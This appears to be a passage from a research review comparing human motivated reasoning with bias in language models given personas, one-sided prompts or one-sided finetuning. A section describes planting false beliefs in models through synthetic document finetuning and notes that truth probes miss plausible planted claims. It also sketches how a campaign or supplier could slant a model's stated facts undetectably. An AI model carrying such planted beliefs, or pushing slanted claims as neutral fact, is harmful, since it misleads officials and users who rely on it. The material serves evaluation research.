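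Larger rewards for accuracy did little to reduce the bias. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize for an accurate answer at 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but the estimate is too rough to distinguish this difference from chance. The more experienced half of the debaters showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points instead of 10, but were just as overconfident in their side's case. Judges expected the bias. They predicted gaps of 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 in confidence, and the actual gaps at those tournaments were 7.8 and 7.2.

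The factual questions were hard, however. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have won the prize 75% of the time. Debaters won it about 65% of the time, and the judges, who had no side, won it 69% of the time. Because the debaters knew so little about the questions, their beliefs were presumably easy to change. An air-quality specialist who argued for the congestion charge might shift less.

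Debaters finished their preparation with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that their beliefs shifted because they judged the motion by the arguments they had, without allowing for why they had those and not others. Kelly's example of a man known only through an enemy's stories involves the same error, except that debaters produce the one-sided evidence themselves. This imbalance accounts statistically for only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Even these shares may be too high, because people who are already convinced may find supporting arguments more easily.

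One theory is that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, since a speaker who believes the case shows fewer signs of doubt. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament suited the side they later drew scored slightly higher. Because the draw was random, this isn't simply a matter of better speakers choosing better sides. But the evidence for this link is weak (p < 0.10, while the usual threshold is 0.05), and Schwardmann and colleagues call it only indicative.

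### Older experiments with assigned sides

Psychologists found similar shifts in the 1950s. Janis and King made people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, and compared them with others who only listened to the speech or read out a prepared text. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that the improvisers' private opinions moved furthest towards the view in the speech. Janis and King thought the improvisers convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, which is close to the explanation from the debating tournaments.

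Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation, cognitive dissonance. A person who believes one thing and has publicly said another feels pressure to make the two consistent, and can do so by changing the belief. A good excuse for saying it, such as a large payment, reduces the pressure. Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour moving spools and turning pegs, then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. When students later rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5, those paid $1 averaged 1.35, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had not told anyone the tasks were fun averaged −0.45. Each group had only 20 people.

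If dissonance is the cause, people should change their minds more when they chose to make the statement. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees shifted towards that view more than students who wrote a neutral essay, but that having a choice of essay made no difference. Writing the case seems to be enough to change attitudes, but the study doesn't show why. Dissonance could still be the cause if being offered a choice didn't make the students feel any freer.

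The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied the effect using a legal dispute. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, for which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. The experimenters randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and rewarded both for guessing close to the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

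One experiment in the series varied when people learned their role. Those who knew it before they read the file disagreed more than those who learned it afterwards, and were less likely to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in their review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the gap in judgments in the repeat was about half the original.

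Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned roles to 391 law students in mock Supreme Court arguments of a real insider-trading case. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played the judge and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In most classes, students made their predictions within 40 minutes of getting their roles. One class got its roles five days ahead and showed almost the same gap.

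Spamann prefers not to call this motivated reasoning, because such biases persist after the role ends, when people no longer have a motive to distort their view. The term would still fit under the definition used here for models, in which a motive is anything in the training or prompt that favours a conclusion. Whatever the effect is called, what the students had just done in role slanted the answer they gave out of role, and the council official has to worry about the same thing.

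### Biased scrutiny and "consider the opposite"

In most of these experiments, people had to build a case. Other researchers have studied how people judge evidence when they already hold a view, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with capital punishment. In 2006 the political scientists Taber and Lodge reported a similar bias when people read balanced sets of arguments on political issues. Participants readily accepted arguments for their own side, dismissed those for the other, and ended up with stronger attitudes.

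In two experiments reported in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), prompting people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment looked at how people assess new evidence about social issues, and the other at how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The prompt was either a direct instruction or materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Someone reading the university group's pollution study could apply this by asking whether six monitors would have seemed too few if the study had found cleaner air.

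Babcock and her colleagues tried a version of this on their litigants. After assigning roles and handing out the file, they asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the rest. Only 4% of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. These figures are rough because there were only 49 pairs, but the difference is large. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which had no effect because people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves.

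A reminder to be neutral didn't clearly help Spamann's students either. Before making their predictions, half of the last two classes read a message saying that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 without it. That 5-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

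Writing down the weaknesses in their own case helped litigants, but an hour of hearing them from opponents had no measurable effect on debaters. One possible reason is that debaters treat each opposing argument as something to rebut, whereas the litigants had to state the weakness themselves and leave it unanswered. None of these experiments tested this explanation, and the settings differ in many other ways. If it is right, it is a problem for the transport campaign, because its training examples never leave an objection unanswered.

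### Partisans who accept unwelcome facts

Some political scientists think biased scrutiny is much less common than the classic studies suggest. The most striking claim was the backfire effect, in which unwelcome facts make people more committed to the view those facts contradict. Later experiments, including those by Guess and Coppock and by Wood and Porter, found that people shifted their views towards the unwelcome information.

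Most of the classic studies also didn't randomize the motive, so differences in prior knowledge or values could explain their results. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, gives an example from Taber and Lodge's materials. One argument against gun control was that handgun accidents had killed fewer than 15 young children. A reader who rejects this argument may simply care more about those children than about the right to bear arms. This is a strong objection to studies of existing opinions, but it doesn't affect the debating and courtroom experiments, which assigned sides at random.

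In 2016, Kim tested how partisans respond to evidence about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under Barack Obama. The 1,514 American participants read either an unrelated text or an article with strong or weak evidence that the law was speeding up or slowing down the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the article's conclusion. All eight estimates of the effect of an unwelcome article were statistically significant, and on average the articles brought the parties' attitudes to the law about 4 percentage points closer together. Over the following months, people did not forget unwelcome information faster than welcome information.

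Weak evidence persuaded people less than strong evidence, but it didn't make partisans any more selective. This counts somewhat against Kunda's view that people resist unwelcome evidence when they can find a way to refute it. It also suggests that an easy rebuttal may not produce bias unless something prompts people to use it.

Hostility may be such a prompt. In 2018 Kim asked 4,506 people about the same law, but first had party supporters write about either why they were dissatisfied with their own party or why they preferred it and disliked the other. The articles they then read were either polite or contained insults, such as calling politicians "idiotic". In the calm condition, where people had criticized their own party and read a polite article, an unwelcome article moved attitudes by 6 points and a welcome one by 4. In the hostile conditions, where people had criticized the other party,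 read insults, or both, an unwelcome article moved attitudes by 3 points and a welcome one by 7, so the same article left the parties further apart. In the calm condition, but not the hostile ones, people's opinions changed in almost the same way as in Kim's simulation of unbiased Bayesians.

Kim presents the writing task as a way of stirring up partisan feeling, but it may also have given people arguments. Listing reasons to prefer their party is much like what debaters do in their 15 minutes, and listing its faults is close to considering the opposite. The task can't separate the effect of feeling from the effect of arguments, but insults alone pushed opinions in the same direction, so feeling probably played some part. The 2016 experiment had no writing task, so partisans' openness to unwelcome evidence doesn't require them to criticize their own party first.

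So people with strong partisan views can still learn, and 15 minutes of preparing to argue can shift people's beliefs on a subject they didn't choose. At the tournaments, the assigned side affected factual beliefs and confidence more than politics did. This is a reason to study the effects of advocacy training on a model separately from the model's earlier opinions.

### What might carry over to models

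The debating experiments show a change in the beliefs that debaters state when they are out of role. They don't show that debaters dismiss disconfirming evidence, because nobody gave them a new study and measured how much their beliefs changed. The lawsuit experiment comes closest to testing this, since people who knew their role before reading the file drew different conclusions from the same pages. An advocacy-tuned model is in a similar position when it reads the university study, because it was trained first. But a language model differs from a student in so many ways that the human results can only suggest hypotheses about models.

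Having more arguments for one side seems the most likely cause to carry over to a model, because it doesn't require feelings. If the model's answer to the official depends on which arguments it most readily produces, the campaign's one-sided training should raise the model's estimate, and training on equally good arguments for both sides should raise it less or not at all. A prompt might have a similar effect within one conversation, because once a model has written ten arguments for the charge, they are part of the text from which it predicts its next answer.

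Janis and King found that people changed their minds more when they improvised than when they read from a script, so a model rewarded for arguments it produces itself might shift more than one finetuned to copy the staff's replies. The analogy is loose, though, since finetuning changes the weights no matter who wrote the text.

Rewarding a model for sounding convinced could also matter. A model has no nervous manner to hide, but a simulated resident might find a flat statement more persuasive than a hedged one, and reinforcement learning would then train the model to stop hedging. This needn't change the probability the model gives the official. An experimenter would have to check whether training a model to sound certain in role also makes it more confident out of role. Separately, they would have to check whether models argue better for answers they already give.

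Some remedies may also carry over to models better than others. A prompt from He and colleagues that asked models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped, and it resembles the general reminders that failed with people. Making a model write out the specific weaknesses of its case before it gives an estimate would be closer to what worked for the litigants.

Self-image is less likely to play a part in a finetuned model. In dissonance theory, people change a belief because it clashes with something they have said, but a model may not have held the opposite view or chosen to speak against it. The multilab replication suggests that choice may not matter much even in people.

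Group loyalty is harder to rule out. A model doesn't belong to a party, but it learned from a lot of text by people who do, and it might respond as they do when someone insults their side. A tester could give the congestion-charge model the same pollution study with either a polite covering note or one calling the charge's supporters idiots, and see whether the model lowers its estimate less after the insult.

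## Does instructing a model to take a side bias its judgment?

The transport campaign could prompt an ordinary model to speak for supporters of the congestion charge, without training it. Any bias that follows must then come from the text the model is reading. Experiments of this kind are inexpensive, and they show how much bias a campaign could cause through prompting alone.

### Models with a persona

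One method is to give the model a persona, an identity described in the prompt. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas covering four political and socio-demographic attributes, and tested them on two tasks from studies of people. In the first task, models were up to 9% worse at telling true news headlines from false ones with a persona than without one.

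In the second task, the models interpreted numerical results. Dan Kahan and colleagues popularised this kind of task in 2013, using tables in which the obvious reading is wrong. Suppose pollution fell in 45 of 60 cities with a congestion charge and in 20 of 24 cities without one. The charge looks effective because 45 is more than 20, but pollution fell in only 75% of cities with the charge, compared with 83% of those without it. Dash and colleagues found that models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to read evidence on gun control correctly when the correct answer suited their assigned politics. That increase is relative, so a rise from 40% correct to 76% would be enough to produce it.

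The gun-control result is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the headline result, because a persona can lower accuracy without favouring any conclusion. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), for example, reports that models told to be a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests than models told to be an able-bodied person. That drop looks like the effect of a stereotype, since the models had no position to defend. By contrast, a model that reads a table correctly only when the answer suits its side is favouring a conclusion.

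The model may still be following its prompt. Telling a model to answer as a committed conservative is a request for imitation, and committed people do misread such tables. So this experiment measures how a model responds to evidence in role, and doesn't show what the same model would tell the council official. The result should worry a campaign that expects a persona to change only the model's tone.

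Dash and colleagues also tried prompts meant to remove the bias, but these were largely ineffective. One possible reason is that the model still had its assigned persona, so it had to be both a partisan and an impartial judge.

Models don't always stay in role, however. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes models assigned to defend or attack political statements, each scored for how well the facts supported it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as defender, defended none of the statements that scored −1 and all of those that scored +1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as critic, attacked none that scored zero or higher. Rewording the prompt changed which statements a model would defend, but models still abandoned the role when the facts went against it.

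The tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Dash and colleagues. A model can check a familiar political claim against facts from its training, but it has to reason its way to a conclusion from a table of new figures, which leaves more room for a slant. If that is right, the campaign's model would be more reliable about well-known facts than about the university group's new study.

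### Motives without a persona

An experimenter can also try to give a model a motive without giving it an identity. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of putting ten models through four older experiments on political opinion, which had involved 8,558 people. One concerned a 2007 energy law. The original experimenters told some participants they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them follow their party's position more closely, and told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law. Other experiments varied how polarized the parties appeared or how strong the arguments were.

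Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to compare people's average opinion in each condition with the models'. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. They could not calculate the rest because the models too often declined to answer. Only three of the ten models answered enough questions in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer enough in any.

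A low correlation means that a model's opinions didn't vary across conditions the way people's did. The model could still be biased, since a different kind of bias would also produce a low correlation. The models' opinions were also less consistent with their ratings of the arguments than people's were. In the two experiments that asked for these ratings, people's opinions closely followed which side they thought had the better arguments (tau of 0.79 and 0.90). For the models, this correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.77.

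The two sets of findings are compatible. Telling a model to justify its party loyalty should have little effect if it has no party, and Dash and colleagues gave their models one through personas. The tasks also differed, since Dash and colleagues scored right and wrong answers while Pate and colleagues compared policy opinions. But the personas can't fully explain the difference, because Pate and colleagues repeated one experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, with demographic descriptions in the prompt, and the models still didn't reproduce the human pattern. Perhaps those topics engage party loyalty less than gun control does, but Pate and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

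Asking a model to focus on one side can change its answer, even without a persona. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts that stated a user's belief and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Half the prompts also told the model to focus either on reasons that supported the belief or on reasons that challenged it. The prompts came in matched pairs, so a model that ignored this instruction would still give the matching answer 50% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro.

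The effect extended to settled facts. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models gave the answer the instruction favored 75% of the time, which implies that the instruction decided the answer in about half the matched pairs. Some models brought in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles add up to something else, which is the kind of respectable justification that Kunda's account requires. Having the models reason for longer made no difference.

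When the prompt stated the user's belief without asking for one side, answers matched the belief between 43% and 57% of the time, depending on the topic. So the models responded much more to instructions than to opinions. However, the yes-or-no question came right after the request to focus on one side, and a model could reasonably have treated it as part of the same task. The experiment therefore measures something between arguments made in role and answers given out of role.

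Prompts often fail to remove this kind of bias, so Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, change the model's internal activity instead. They record the numbers a model computes while reading a question worded to support a claim, such as that the flavouring MSG is harmful, and subtract those for the same question worded to challenge it. The difference gives a direction in which they can shift the model's internal activity. The best amount of shift varies by question, so they combine the outputs of several versions of the model, each shifted by a different amount. This consistently reduced the effect of slanted wording on factual accuracy. A campaign could use the method only with a model whose internal activity it can access.

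### Facts left out of a summary

A model can also take a side through what it includes and leaves out. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, asked models to summarise court decisions for different legal roles, such as judge, prosecutor or attorney. They recorded which facts and which parts of the court's reasoning each summary included, and how favourable it was to each party. The models tended to keep what suited the role and omit other material, even when the prompt also told them to be balanced.

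This experiment measures the arguments a model makes in its assigned role, and it detects omissions that fact-checking would miss. A model asked to summarise the university study for the campaign might mention the six monitors but omit the two years of readings. Every sentence would be accurate, but if the council official reads only the summary, or gives it to a second model for an impartial assessment, the official won't learn about the readings.

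### One-sided arguments in the prompt

The campaign might paste in its best arguments without giving the model a role. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five models on 30 disputed questions in politics, history and religion. With each question, he included three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side, having checked them for false information. He asked every question 50 times and recorded the majority answer.

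Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10% of the questions without arguments and 43% with them. Across the models and ways of asking, agreement with the arguments usually rose and never fell, but most answers that had been opposed or neutral stayed that way. Agreement dropped when Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for other questions, so the models were responding to what the arguments said, not just to the presence of persuasive text.

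The models gave these answers out of role, but it is hard to say how much of the movement is bias. A good argument should change the mind of someone who hasn't heard it. But the models had probably seen most of these arguments in training, and a careful reader would take into account that they were all picked from one side. Because the questions have no agreed answers, we can't calculate how far a model should have moved.

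Models can move just as readily the other way. *MillStone* (2025) tested how models respond to arguments on disputed issues. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Llama 3.1 405B gave an opinion against the law every time. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted their stance by more than 50%. On a few issues, one-sided arguments moved a model away from the side they supported. Some views hardly move. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) lists "Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public" among the claims on which models were most rigid.

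A model that abandons its position after one sentence is giving too much weight to whatever it read last, which is the opposite of dismissing disconfirming evidence. This suggests that including at least one serious, unanswered objection among the supporting arguments would be an easy safeguard for a campaign that relies on prompts.

With long texts, the general slant seems to matter more than the individual arguments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and asked them 51 survey questions before and afterwards. Grok 4 changed its answer 27% of the time and GPT-5 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. For a smaller set of texts and questions, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. Even with 200 sentences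 gone, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cisneros-Velarde's result, because his replacement arguments were about an unrelated subject, whereas a conservative book keeps its slant when its passages on gun control are removed.

### Writing an essay and then giving a view

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the psychologists' essay-writing experiment on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia. It rated him higher after praising him and lower after criticizing him. In the first study, which had 150 runs, the gap between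 the ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.8 standard deviations.

That figure isn't comparable to the quarter of a standard deviation at the debating tournaments, though it looks much larger. The standard deviation in the tournaments measures how much hundreds of people differ from one another, whereas here it measures how much one model's answers vary when the same procedure is repeated. If those answers have a standard deviation of only a tenth of a point, a shift of four tenths gives an effect of 4 standard deviations.

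In a second study, with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues either told the model to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose which to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. The gap was 4.2 standard deviations with the supposed choice and 3.2 without. Another model graded the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the result. Because choice mattered, as dissonance theory predicts, they concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self.

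The large replication with students found no such effect of choice, so GPT-4o fits the textbook theory better than the students did. It may have learned the pattern from decades of writing about dissonance, but this experiment can't show that.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer a simpler explanation. They repeated the first study in three versions, and in each one either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The ratings shifted towards the essay's position in every case, so a one-sided essay in the conversation is enough, even if the model didn't write it. This is a strong objection to treating the main effect as self-persuasion, but it is weaker against the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues didn't retest. On choice, they point out only that small changes in a prompt's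 wording can have large and arbitrary effects. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), respond that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and that they can answer the criticism with new data.

Geng and colleagues also had pairs of models argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of questions about whether to help with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its answer in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. But each model read its opponent's case as well as writing its own, so these changes can't be attributed to self-persuasion. The human debaters, by contrast, moved towards the side they had argued.

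### After the role ends

In most of these experiments, the instruction was still in the prompt when the researchers asked their question.

| Study | Change it measures | What was in force when the question came |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Response to new evidence, in role | The persona |
| Pate and colleagues | Opinions, with no role | The motivating cue |
| Adas and colleagues | Partly arguments in role, partly answers out of role | The request to focus on one side |
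| Cho and colleagues | Arguments in role | The legal role |
| Cisneros-Velarde | Answers out of role | No role, but the arguments remained |
| Geng and colleagues | Answers out of role | The task was over, but its text remained |
| Lehr and colleagues | Answers out of role | The task was over, but the essay remained |

None of these studies compares stated confidence with outcomes. The official most needs to know how far a new study changes a model's estimate after the model has been given a side and the role has ended, and none of these studies measures that.

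The essay experiment shows that a slant can outlast the instruction that produced it. Telling GPT-4o to disregard the essay didn't remove the effect while the essay was still in the conversation. A new conversation would remove it, because the text would be gone and the weights haven't changed. The official can therefore get an answer from a prompted model that is no more slanted than the original model's by starting again without the campaign's instruction. Starting a new conversation with a finetuned model doesn't undo the training.

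A new conversation can still include earlier material, though, because many assistants now save notes about their conversations and load them into later ones. If the campaign's model saves a summary of its exchange with an angry resident, the official's new conversation may begin with a page of arguments for the charge.

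## What else changes when a model is trained on one-sided text?

A model trained to imitate one-sided text may give different answers even when it isn't asked to argue a side, and even if it was never rewarded for persuading anyone. Starting a new conversation won't undo any such change. Researchers have looked for these changes in what models state as fact, in their political leanings, and in how readily they start arguing.

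### False claims that survive a challenge

The closest evidence on dismissal comes from Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic document finetuning to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were technical, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or were plausible news stories. For comparison, they also put each claim into a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

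The researchers then tried to get the models to drop the claims. In one test, the model read a passage that assumed the false claim was true and had to say what was wrong with it. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. The models mostly kept claims they had learned from documents, apart from blatant falsehoods, but often dropped claims they had been given in a prompt. The same had happened when the researchers told models to distrust their training. The models defended the claims they kept with details from the training documents. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

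In one published transcript of such a debate, the planted claim was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. In fact, 59% of voters rejected the amendment. The challenger never mentioned this result, and instead kept objecting that such a narrow win could not have brought in an abortion ban straight away. The model pointed to high turnout in rural counties and agreed that the matter was complex, but never dropped the claim. A narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment, so the model was resisting a weak argument, not good evidence. The prompted model faced similar objections and ended by apologising for its story. It was right to doubt the claim, but the challenger's objections didn't show that the claim was false.

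A model can also change its view very little because it starts out very confident. The null result in the university study multiplies the odds that the congestion charge works by about 0.29. A model that starts at 0.70 should therefore fall to 0.40, but if training has raised its starting probability to 0.97, it should fall only to 0.90. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, although the second makes the model look much more stubborn.

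The difference would show up over several studies. After seven null results and three favourable ones, the overconfident model's probability should fall to about 0.09. The reader who discounts only null results would still be at 0.58, despite starting at just 0.80. Slocum and colleagues measured how often answers matched the planted claim, not how far a probability moved, so their tests can't distinguish a model that dismisses evidence from one that is only overconfident.

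The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, and told it to question whether its knowledge was reliable. They tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), but none consistently weakened the claims. The model changed sides mid-reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did so on a plausible claim, it usually moved from the truth to the falsehood. In one example, it noted that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F, then settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

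The researchers also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classified the planted claims as true, except for the most blatant ones. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used probes that had to find a pattern separating truth from falsehood across many topics. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. A claim that a congestion charge cleaned a city's air is about as plausible as the claims they missed, so a probe might not reveal that a campaign had planted it.

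### Contradictions and search results

Slocum and colleagues also showed the models outside facts that conflicted with the planted claims. The models kept the claims and often explained the conflict away, for instance by saying vaguely that the subject required a nuanced understanding. If the official pointed out that asthma admissions in the charging zone had not fallen, a model like this might reply that the link between traffic and health is complex.

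Search results worked much better. When the researchers made it appear that the trained model had just searched the web and found several paragraphs describing the truth, its belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But search results also easily swayed the original model. When they described a world in which the false claim was true, it adopted the claim, and for most kinds of claim it did so about as often as the trained model returned to the truth.

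In this rough comparison of a tuned and an untuned model, contrary evidence overturned a planted falsehood about as easily as a truth learned through ordinary training, so it doesn't show that the tuned model was especially resistant. But the search results stated outright that the claim was wrong and described the truth in detail. A real air-quality study gives a model much more to criticise, such as the number of monitors or the choice of comparison cities, and these models had no training in finding such faults.

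The same description also had more effect when it appeared as a web search result than in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). An evaluator who shows a model the university study should therefore present it the same way each time.

### Would a campaign's replies plant a claim?

The transport campaign trained its model on objections and replies, not news stories. Slocum and colleagues found that made-up conversations could plant claims as effectively as documents did if the model was trained to predict both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, worked less well. The effect usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The campaign's several thousand replies are probably shorter, so it might be near the lower end of that range.

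The model came to believe plausible claims more easily, and it made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions or none. Warnings that a document was false reduced belief only in the blatantly false claims. But when each training conversation told the model that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true, the model didn't come to believe them, and it answered normally once the researchers removed that instruction. Replies that a model learns as its own answers may therefore affect it more than those it learns as part of an acknowledged role.

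Sutradhar and Roger developed a hybrid of prompting and finetuning. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, and put each document's fact in a marked section of the prompt. They then put new facts in that section and asked simple questions about them. The original model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of responses. It did so in 65% after training on 100 facts, and in 86% after training on 10,000. When the section was empty, the model's beliefs were the same as before training.

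The model held these beliefs less firmly when challenged than beliefs it learned from documents about a single fact. In the test, a user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, without giving any details from them. A model that changes its answer may be responding to the user's disapproval, so the test measures sycophancy as well as openness to evidence.

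If the method works on larger models, a supplier could train one model and let each client fill in its own facts. The official might then hear the campaign's claims stated as general knowledge, with no sign that they came from a prompt.

### Economics answers that change other opinions

One-sided text can change a model's views without containing anything false. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each of 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. They finetuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

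Another model then rated the political lean of each copy's answers on other subjects. The researchers also gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. In the table, negative numbers are shifts to the right of the original model and positive numbers are shifts to the left.

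| Topic | Right-leaning answers, finetuned | Right-leaning answers, prompted | Left-leaning answers, finetuned | Left-leaning answers, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

On economics, five examples in a prompt had most of the effect of finetuning. On other topics, left-leaning examples reproduced much of the shift from finetuning, but right-leaning ones reproduced very little. A campaign could therefore use a few-shot prompt as a quick test of what finetuning might do, but seeing little shift wouldn't show that finetuning was safe.

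Training on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so not all of the rightward shift came from right-leaning content. The gap between the right- and left-trained copies better measures the effect of taking a side. On criminal justice, that gap was 0.47, although neither copy had trained on the subject.

Several checks suggest that the shift was real and not an artifact of the rating model. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The same pattern appeared in multiple-choice questions, which need no rating model, and scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original. However, the shifts were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral material roughly halved the leftward shift and reduced the rightward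 shift even more.

The tone of the training text also affected how often the model expressed extreme views. Graham and colleagues asked each copy eight open questions of the form "What do you think about X?", mostly about social groups, and repeated each one 20 times. The copy trained on right-leaning academic answers gave extreme views in 28% of its responses. A copy trained on the same answers, rewritten in the usual style of a chat assistant, did so in 2%. The original model and the copies trained on balanced answers never did. The combination of academic tone and right-leaning content may have suggested a particular kind of author, whose other opinions the model then imitated, even though academic prose is not extreme in itself.

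Ordinary business material had similar effects. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic answers did on average. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice on diversity and inclusion, moved the model left almost as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. A model trained to defend a congestion charge might also change its answers on housing or policing, where the official would have no reason to suspect the campaign's influence.

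### Supplement marketing and dangerous beliefs

In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of supplement marketing. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the range studied, but the text emphasised whatever helped sell the product. The campaign's replies could easily be selective in the same way, even if every sentence were accurate.

The researchers then gave each model 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Another model scored each answer from 0 (fully endorsing the delusion or plan) to 1 (fully pushing back).

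| Training text | Pushback score |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 |
| Supplement marketing | 0.59 |
| Accurate food-safety advice, plain scientific style | 0.82 |
| Accurate food-safety advice, wellness-magazine style | 0.58 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic style | 0.82 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic style | 0.82 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 0.51 |

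Selective truth may not be the cause of the worrying fall from 0.74 to 0.59. The economics answers were also selective, and models trained on them pushed back more than the original model did. The two accurate food-safety sets were supposed to differ only in style, yet training on one gave a score of 0.82 and training on the other gave 0.58, which suggests that tone was the cause. But in the published example, the wellness version also replaces some of the science with personal habits, so the content differed slightly too.

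The supplement text had no even-handed version to compare it with, so we can't separate the effect of leaving out drawbacks from the effect of sounding like a salesperson. Tone also doesn't explain every result. Right-leaning business advice lowered the score to 0.51, while left-leaning business advice left it almost unchanged at 0.73.

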